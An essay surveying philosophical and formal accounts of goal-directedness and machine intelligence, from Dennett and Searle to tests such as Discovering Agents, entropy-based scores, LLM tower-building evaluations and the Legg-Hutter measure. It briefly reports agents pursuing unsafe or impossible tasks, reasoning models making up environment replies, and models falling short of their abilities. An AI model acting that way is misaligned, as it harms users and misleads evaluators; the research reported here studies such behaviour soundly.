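Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than dot by dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct" the shorter description. People often accept inexact descriptions too, such as "bars with 25% noise", because they don't care which dots are wrong. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. He compares them to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open. He contrasts centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but, as far as anyone knows, useless.

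Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which every cell of a grid is either on or off. The only rule is that, at each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. Yet some groups of five cells, known as gliders, move across the grid, and one could in principle build a computer out of gliders and other such groups. This computer could play chess, though the grid would be enormous. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a machine that contains a general-purpose computer and can also copy itself.

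You could predict the next chess move with certainty by applying the Game of Life's rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. But someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can make a good guess in her head, with a small risk of being wrong because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck the machine. An observer can therefore know the mechanism completely and still gain a great deal from describing the outcome, so people who describe a system by its goals are not always ignorant of how it works.

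Dennett does leave the observer some choice. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown uses a more complicated one that is wrong less often. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place bets faster. Similarly, two accounts of a person's beliefs and desires might both predict her well over the years yet disagree about a major decision. Dennett counts both patterns as real, but he thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is correct, so the choice between them would be up to the observer.

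This view differs from Sutton's partly in emphasis. Sutton is right that which description is more useful depends on the observer as well as the system. Similarly, how easy a staircase is to climb depends on the length of the climber's legs, but its steps are 18 cm high whoever is climbing. The system still contributes something, because how reliably the thermostat keeps the house at 20°C doesn't depend on the observer.

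The French philosopher Pascal Engel objected that the idea of a pattern is too weak to do what Dennett wants. In *Le patternalisme de Dennett* (1995), he complained that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how the intentional level is related to more physical ones. The objection has some merit. Wallpaper and the tides both have patterns that can be described briefly, but neither has a goal. Being compressible may show that a pattern is real without showing that it is a pattern of goal-seeking. The pattern also has to be of the right kind, such as the fixed ends and varied means that James looked for in the frog.

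### A rock that wants to stay still

If goals depend on descriptions, it may seem that anything could have a goal. In his 2001 note on the mind, Sutton granted that people could describe a rock as choosing to do nothing, provided they also gave it the purpose of staying put. *True Believers* similarly describes the lectern in Dennett's lecture room as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

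Dennett replies that giving the lectern beliefs and desires doesn't help anyone predict its behavior, because everyone already knew what it would do and he made up the beliefs to fit.

This is right, as long as we compare the outcome description with the simplest mechanistic description that predicts the system's behavior. By that standard, a rock has no goal. "The rock will stay where it is" is short and nearly always true, but "rocks stay where they are unless something pushes them hard enough" is almost as short, and it also predicts that a kicked rock will stop somewhere else and not come back. The rock would easily pass Sutton's test if we instead compared the outcome description with a list of the positions and velocities of all the rock's atoms, which is far less useful.

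### Observers who can predict everything

If neuroscientists could one day predict everything the nurse does from the state of her brain and her surroundings, she might, by Sutton's wording, have no goals from their point of view. If everyone could make the same predictions, she might have no goals from anyone's point of view. That seems absurd, because nothing about her would have changed.

The philosopher Robert Nozick put a similar objection to Dennett, using Martians who know enough physics to predict people particle by particle. Dennett answered that the Martians would still miss something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move on the telephone as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they might not notice that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

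He also imagined a contest in prediction between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone and asks the caller to pick up some wine on the way home because the boss is coming to dinner. The human, listening to her, predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. If the Martian knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to it.

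Dennett's answer needs a small correction, because the Martian need not miss the pattern. A good enough Martian could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger or the road had been closed. After enough of these calculations, it would discover that the same result keeps turning up. This strengthens Dennett's case, because it means the pattern can be found through physics.

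*Real Patterns* gives a more practical reply to Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett grants that physical predictions are more accurate than design-stance predictions, which are more accurate than intentional ones, but greater accuracy usually requires an unmanageable amount of computation. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but it is practically impossible to do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. So the neuroscientists would probably go on using the nurse's goals to plan the ward's rota, and she would still count as having goals even by Sutton's wording.

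The wording gives the wrong answer if computation is unlimited. The easiest fix is to say that a system has a goal if an observer with limited time and knowledge would find its outcomes a more useful guide than its mechanism, whether or not such an observer exists. The nurse would then have goals even on a planet of Nozick's Martians. Sutton doesn't put it this way, but the change keeps most of what he wanted.

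A more ordinary problem is that real observers learn. If a programmer studies her chess program until she can predict it from its code, it no longer has a goal for her. McCarthy defined intelligence as part of the ability to achieve goals, so the program would seem to have lost its intelligence too. But if it won 70 out of 100 games against members of the local club before she studied it, it will presumably do so again afterward, because only her way of predicting it has changed. A measure of its intelligence should therefore depend on how many games it wins.

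A person can also predict a system without understanding it. Someone who owns two copies of a chess program that makes no random choices can predict one perfectly by giving the other the same moves, even if she knows nothing about chess or programming. She can also test traps on one copy before using them against the other. Sutton explains understanding as prediction and control, and the owner has both, but it would be odd to conclude that she understands the program by its mechanism.

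### Searle and the desire for a cold beer

The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that whether something has a mind could depend on the stance people take toward it. Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, as a desire for beer is about beer. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle called the intentionality of his own desire for a cold beer intrinsic, meaning that the desire really had it. The meaning of a sentence or a map is also real, but it derives from the people who use it. Other things only appear to have intentional states. Searle quotes a pharmacology journal that called the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and attributed decision-making to its wall. He thought people could usefully talk this way as long as they didn't take it literally.

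He argued that anyone who denies the distinction must find minds everywhere. His example was a dropped stone, which behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth and were following the rule S = ½gt², where S is the distance it falls, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. But adding a desire doesn't improve on the formula's prediction of the fall. If there is a table in the way, the stone lands on it and stays there. Sutton's criterion therefore doesn't make the whole universe mental, even if a careless version would.

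The gut is a harder case. It adjusts how it mixes food, and how fast it moves the food along, according to the amount and composition of what arrives. A physiologist might find it more useful to describe the gut by its results than by its individual cells and muscle fibres. Sutton could then say that the gut has a goal, in a limited sense, while Searle would say that it only appears to have one. They could still agree about everything the gut does, because Sutton isn't claiming that it feels or wants anything.

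The disagreement is mainly about people. A woman who is completely paralysed and can't communicate can surely still want a drink of water badly, even though she brings about no outcomes that anyone could use to predict her. Searle is right that her desire doesn't depend on an observer. Sutton dismisses the question of whether a system "really" has a goal, which is too quick if the question is whether the system wants anything. His dismissal is more defensible if the question is whether it achieves goals, which is all that McCarthy's definition requires.

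Searle also raised a problem for the other half of that definition, the word "computational". In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that nothing is a computer purely by virtue of its physics, because someone has to treat certain physical states as 0s and 1s. He claimed that even the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He accepted that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer.

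If so, the "computational part" of an ability would also be observer-relative. But in the same talk Searle contrasts computers with carburettors and thermostats, which people classify by their physical effects. So by his account, a thermostat's keeping a house at 20°C is an ordinary physical fact. This probably supports McCarthy and Sutton more than Searle intended.

### Choosing a frame of reference

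Some researchers in Sutton's own field have taken observer-relativity further than he did. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, depends on a "reference frame". They start from four conditions that an agent has to meet, and argue that each requires somebody to make a choice:

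- An agent has a boundary that separates it from its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. In a formal model of causes, the answer can change with the variables that the modeller includes.
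- It has a goal. But any behaviour fits some goal, and a rock might be trying to convince everyone that it is a rock.
- It adapts its actions to what it observes. A fixed policy gives different actions for different observations, so it seems adaptive, but the policy itself never changes, so in another sense it isn't.

The argument about goals has a mathematical version, which arises when researchers try to work out a system's reward from its behaviour, as they sometimes do. A reward of zero at every moment is consistent with anything the system might do, because every policy then earns the same total. Researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to get a more informative answer. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness, the principle Dennett and Sutton favour, as one way to choose a frame, but they don't claim to know which principles are defensible.

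Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train doing 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame, but there is a right answer in each frame, and physicists can convert one into the other. Nobody yet has such a rule for agency, and Abel and colleagues say they have yet to define their frames precisely. Some of their examples also look more like vagueness than relativity. Whether a man of 180 cm counts as tall depends on where people draw the line, although his height is the same wherever they draw it.

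The range of plausible interpretations also narrows as systems become more complicated. In *True Believers*, Dennett noted that a thermostat's control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so its goal depends on its connections. But if engineers let it see people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing, it would be very hard to find anything else it could be doing besides keeping a room warm. For people, Dennett thought the danger that two completely different interpretations would work equally well was negligible in practice.

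Even for simple devices, an experiment can often rule out a proposed goal. Abel and colleagues point out that one could say a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of setting it to 20°C. Suppose the fault is that the heater has jammed at 4 kW, which keeps the house 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 0°C outside, the house is at 20°C, just as it would be with a working thermostat. When it warms up to 10°C outside, a working thermostat would halve the heat, but the jammed heater takes the house to 30°C.

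## Formal tests of whether a system has a goal

A homeowner who suspects her heater has jammed can check by comparing what happens in the house with what a working thermostat would do. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, published three ways to turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. All three restrict which goals count, because otherwise every system would have a goal.

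### Every behaviour maximises something

A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly a system prefers it. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as something that acts to maximise the expected value of this number. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function.

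Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) wrote down such a function in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It gives 1 point whenever the system does what it would in fact do in that situation, and 0 points for anything else. The nurse would get a point for cycling when it is dry, for taking the bus when it rains, and for oversleeping if that is what she does. Like the beliefs Dennett made up for his lectern, this function fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't help anyone predict it.

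Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify what someone wants. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. One explanation of the nurse is that she wants to be punctual and plans well. Another is that she wants to be late but plans as badly as possible, so she always does the opposite of what would make her late. Both predict the same behaviour, and the second is barely more complicated, since it only reverses the reward and the planner. The trivial explanation can even be simpler than a sensible one, because a sensible one has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want always requires assumptions that observation can't supply.

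Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the problem arises when utility functions can apply to whole histories of actions. A test therefore has to limit what a goal can be about, and any limit risks excluding goals the system has.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, based their test on Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances. They consider two families of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that leads directly from what it observes to what it does. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The calculation has three steps:

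1. Work out how probable the observed behaviour would be for each device in the family, and average the results, giving more weight to devices that seemed more plausible beforehand. Call the average D.
2. Do the same for each goal an agent might have. Call this average A.
3. The probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D), if both families seemed equally likely at the start.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

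| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's detour on the way to the blue balloon was only weak evidence against its having a goal. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard that balloon is to reach. A model that gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have made the random path about 20 times as probable as the device family did. So when the test classes something as a device, this may only mean that the agent explanation was even worse.

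The results also depend heavily on what the experimenter assumes about agents. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was much better if they could occasionally change goals.

Because the list has only four goals, nobody can invent a special goal to fit a twitching triangle, but the test also can't detect any goal that isn't on the list. When the triangle followed the walls, for example, one could say that it wanted to avoid bumping into them, but no agent in the experiment could have that goal. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that includes every goal and every device a computer could represent and gives more weight to shorter descriptions. But an agent's description doesn't have to include the work of planning,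 which gives agents an advantage, and they warn that "everything may look like an agent" as a result. They suggest making each extra bit in a goal's description count double, which is reasonable, but they don't show that doubling is the right amount.

Their informal examples fit Dennett's view quite well. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go, includes a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. The network's goal can be described in a few words, while describing its mechanism would take an enormous list of numbers.

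### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. They criticise tests that consider only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe might pass such a test if reducing the flow of water were among the goals being tested for, because it does just what an agent with that goal would do. But the rock wouldn't do anything differently if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under their definition.

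Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. Each arrow in this diagram means that one thing affects another:

```
mouse's choice  -->  mouse's position  -->  gets cheese or not
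      ^                     ^                      ^
      |                     |                      |
mouse's rule          chance of slipping     where cheese usually is
```

The top row shows what happens on a single occasion, and the bottom row shows the settings that govern it. The experimenter changes one of the settings on the right, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes too. If it does, she adds an arrow from that setting to the rule.

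If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it goes left, its chance is 30%. These figures reverse if the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, or if the ice is so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would still go right after either change.

| Setting | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Real mouse | Clockwork mouse |
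|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | Right | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 30% | 70% | Left | Right |
| Slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left | Right |

Before the experimenter changes anything, the two mice behave identically. This is James's test, except that the experimenter changes what the mice's actions lead to instead of putting an obstacle in their way.

Further experiments can show what the mouse's goal is. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. If instead its choice no longer affects its position, it will stop adjusting to where the cheese is, because it can't influence whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues count something as a goal only if the system adapts to it for its own sake, and only as long as the system's actions can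 affect it. The trivial utility function fails this test, since a system that does the same thing whatever the consequences never adapts.

To use this method, the experimenter has to be able to change how the world works and make sure that the system finds out, which is much easier in a computer simulation than in an office. She can find a goal only if the diagram includes it or something that leads to it. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they choose the best option after every change, which real mice don't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adds that one can often draw the same situation with or without the bottom row, and the method finds an agent only if the row is there.

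The test is also stricter than Sutton's. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat and its designers together, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. For similar reasons, they usually count the process that trains a program as an agent, but not the finished program if it no longer learns. The test seems too strict for predicting a room's temperature in an ordinary winter, but it helps explain where a thermostat's goal comes from.

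A language model, a program trained first to predict text and often trained further to carry out tasks, may be harder to judge. Its internal settings usually stay fixed while people use it, but if a user tells it that the left and right buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other one. Whether it passes the test then depends on whether being told about a change counts as finding out about it, as it surely would for a person.

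### Scoring predictions in bits

MacDermott and colleagues developed a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They score how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a certain goal predicts its decisions, compared with a guess that treats all its options as equally likely.

The test needs a set of decisions, a utility function, and a way to find out what different policies would lead to. A clumsy system can still have a goal, so the test has to allow for different levels of skill. For each average utility the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the system's decisions. For each decision, they take the logarithm of the probability that this policy assigns to what the system did and subtract the logarithm of the probability under a uniform guess. They add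 up these differences across the decisions, and the score is the average total.

Suppose a system takes the better of two options 90% of the time. If the better option is worth +1 and the worse one −1, the policies to consider choose the better one with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures skill. When β is 0, this is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches certainty. Setting β to about 1.1 gives 90%, which matches the system. The score is then

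0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits

The definition takes the highest score that any of these policies can achieve, which is 0.53. A policy that chose the better option 99% of the time would score only 0.32, because it would predict far fewer mistakes than the system makes. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.37 instead of 0.53 for the same system. In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A system that always chooses the better of two options scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

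A system that took the worse option 90% of the time would also score 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the system's results are an accident, and reliably missing the cheese is also unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead. Scores add up over decisions, so ten independent choices like the one above would give 5.3 bits. A score is therefore better understood as an amount of evidence than as the strength of a desire.

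The test can distinguish a working thermostat from a jammed heater in some conditions but not others. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the goal is to correct the temperature. A working thermostat always switches the heater the right way and scores 1 bit per decision. A heater jammed on is right only half the time and scores 0. But if the room is always too cold during the test, the jammed heater is always right and also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest that combining their measure with interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might overcome it.

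They tested their measure on a simulated agent that has to cross a small grid to a goal square without being blown off a cliff. Policies that made random moves more often had scores closer to 0. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural units, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

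Sometimes nobody knows what a system's goal might be. For example, a company might suspect that its recommendation program is influencing what users like, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues search through many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. In the cliff task, this score stayed above 32 however large the goal was, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like a policy with a narrower goal than its real one.

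A search like this again allows the trivial utility function, which would give any perfectly consistent system the top score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend on variables such as the agent's position, but not directly on its actions. The score then depends on which variables the experimenter includes, and it may be misleadingly low if she leaves out the one the system's goal depends on. Choosing the variables is a particular problem for language models, whose actions consist of producing text. MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed such a model is towards its own text wouldn't be very informative.

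*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises more general objections. A mouse searching a maze for cheese that isn't there scores 0, the same as a mouse wandering about. It is also unclear how specific a goal should be. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and these goals often predict the same movements. With two mice, each may base its choice on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of choices grows.

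Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system. But although the score depends on the decisions, utility function and conditions the experimenter chooses, there is a right answer for each choice, just as there is for the speed of a train passenger once a reference point is chosen. The missing cheese case is less worrying, since an experimenter can put cheese in the maze.

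### How fully language models pursue a given goal

Sutton denies that language models have goals, but people constantly give them goals to pursue. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully such models use their abilities to achieve the goal in their instructions. Tom Everitt had also worked on both *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The new measure is

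(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly. Unlike the three earlier tests, this one takes the goal as given.

The models had to build towers in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Everitt and colleagues gave them four tasks:

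- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models can measure a block as often as they like, but each measurement of an 8 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- Do the same but also build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of moves with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
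- Measure the blocks, plan two equal towers and build them.

To measure each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of these tasks separately. For the first task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a model made errors of that size for every block and picked the two that seemed tallest. Suppose the simulated towers averaged 17 cm, towers of two randomly picked blocks averaged 15 cm, and the model actually achieved 16.5 cm. Its score would be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

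In tests run in March and April 2025, most of the eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell short of using their abilities fully, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

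The scores differed clearly from ordinary performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable property of each model.

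Everitt and colleagues also tried encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results in the first task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities allowed. Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the larger tasks wasn't the main problem.

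Everitt and colleagues describe the gap as a lack of motivation or willingness, but that explanation may be wrong. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be trading off the tower task against other behavior it learned. It might also be poor at judging when another measurement is worthwhile, a skill that the separate tests don't cover. The study used only models that answer without reasoning at length first, because models that do often made up the program's replies. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores may not apply to current ones.

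Some newer models showed the opposite fault in tests. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes tasks that test whether models operating a computer pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or impossible. On average, the models showed this "blind goal-directedness" 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5 was among those with rates of at least 84.4%. Some smaller models looked safer only because they rarely finished what they started. The same model could have both faults, because measuring too few blocks and carrying on with an impossible task are both ways of acting without checking enough first.

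Another approach is to read the plans that models write. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini mentioned the final aim of the game in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Across all the models, players gained more territory on turns when they mentioned it (5.2 on average, compared with 4.1). This is weak evidence about goals, though. Gemini mentioned the final aim more often when it already held a lot of territory, so the mentions may partly be a result of doing well. A player can also pursue victory on every turn without writing it down.

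Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes to a goal square. It made more mistakes when mazes were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal every time.

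They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. An observer could say that the model has a second goal of collecting keys, or that it is pursuing one goal imperfectly because keys usually matter in games. One way to tell these apart would be to move the key further from the route and see how large a detour the model makes.

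Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as several of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. But a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the map guides the model, researchers could change the goal's position on the internal map and see whether the model heads for the new place.

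## Scoring goal achievement across many environments

The small OpenAI model that reached its goal in about seven out of ten mazes is fairly good at mazes, but this isn't much evidence about its general intelligence. McCarthy's definition refers to goals in the plural and to the world as a whole. To turn the definition into a number, someone has to decide which goals and situations count, and how much weight each gets. The best-known attempt is a formula that covers every situation a computer could simulate.

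### From a sentence to a formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected ten definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for common features. Most describe someone who deals with something outside herself, tries to succeed at something, and has to learn because she can't know in advance what she will face. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals in a "wide range" of environments. This is close to McCarthy's definition, which they quote, but it requires the ability to be broad. It also omits the word "computational", although physical strength still can't raise their agents' scores because the agents only receive and send signals.

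An examiner can explain a goal to a person but not to a cat, so Legg and Hutter use reward, as animal trainers do. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player wins $1 if she correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, she should always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess. The environment determines what earns reward, so an examiner can set a different goal by using a different environment.

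The next step is to measure how well an agent does in one environment. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn a reward of 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much more early rewards count than later ones. The agent's score, V, is its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

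Legg and Hutter's "wide range" includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead give simpler environments more weight. They measure complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a trillion random digits have a very high K because a program usually has to list them. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.

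The complete formula is

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because intelligent people do so when they predict. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

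Preferring simple explanations can go badly wrong in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but she doesn't know that the man will shoot her if she says yes to the thirteenth note. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player still scores higher across all environments, because the same game without the gun has a shorter description and so gets more weight.

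Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment could be extremely complicated and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, with K equal to 2 and 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Plain average | Weighted score |
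|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.156 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, and Agent B scores 0.5/4 + 1.0/32. B has the higher unweighted average and a perfect result in the complex environment, but A scores higher overall because the complex environment's three extra bits give it only an eighth of the simple environment's weight.

The measure still rewards generality, even though it favors A, which is nearly useless at one of its two tasks. There are usually many more complex environments than simple ones. If there were four environments with K equal to 5, and each agent's performance was the same in all four, A would score 0.2375 and B 0.25. An agent therefore gains very little by excelling at one complex task but can gain a lot by doing well at many.

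Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as their example of a specialist. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10^(−300) to Deep Blue's score. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This learner would lose every game of chess, but it scores higher because it would exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

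As expected, improving the learner raises its score. The basic version fails in a game that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", because it doesn't remember its last action. A longer memory solves this. Another game has a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a sixteenth of what sliding down earns on the same turn, and climbing up earns nothing. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much over two turns as resting does. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest, so it needs to look two turns ahead to choose climbing.

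AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No one can build it, because it would need the value of K for every environment.

### Optimisation power

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to score a single result in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and an estimate of how likely each would be if nothing were steering towards the better ones. Then

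optimisation power = log₂(1/P)

where P is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good by chance. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system achieves one of the best 8, P is 8/1,024, or 1/128, and the system has 7 bits of optimisation power. Reaching the single best outcome would take 10 bits, and each extra bit means hitting a target half as large.

Unlike the Legg-Hutter score, this measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a reward. It also applies to a single real-world outcome. The number can be evidence that something was pursuing a goal, since a result that would be very unlikely by chance needs an explanation. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits is evidence that none is present.

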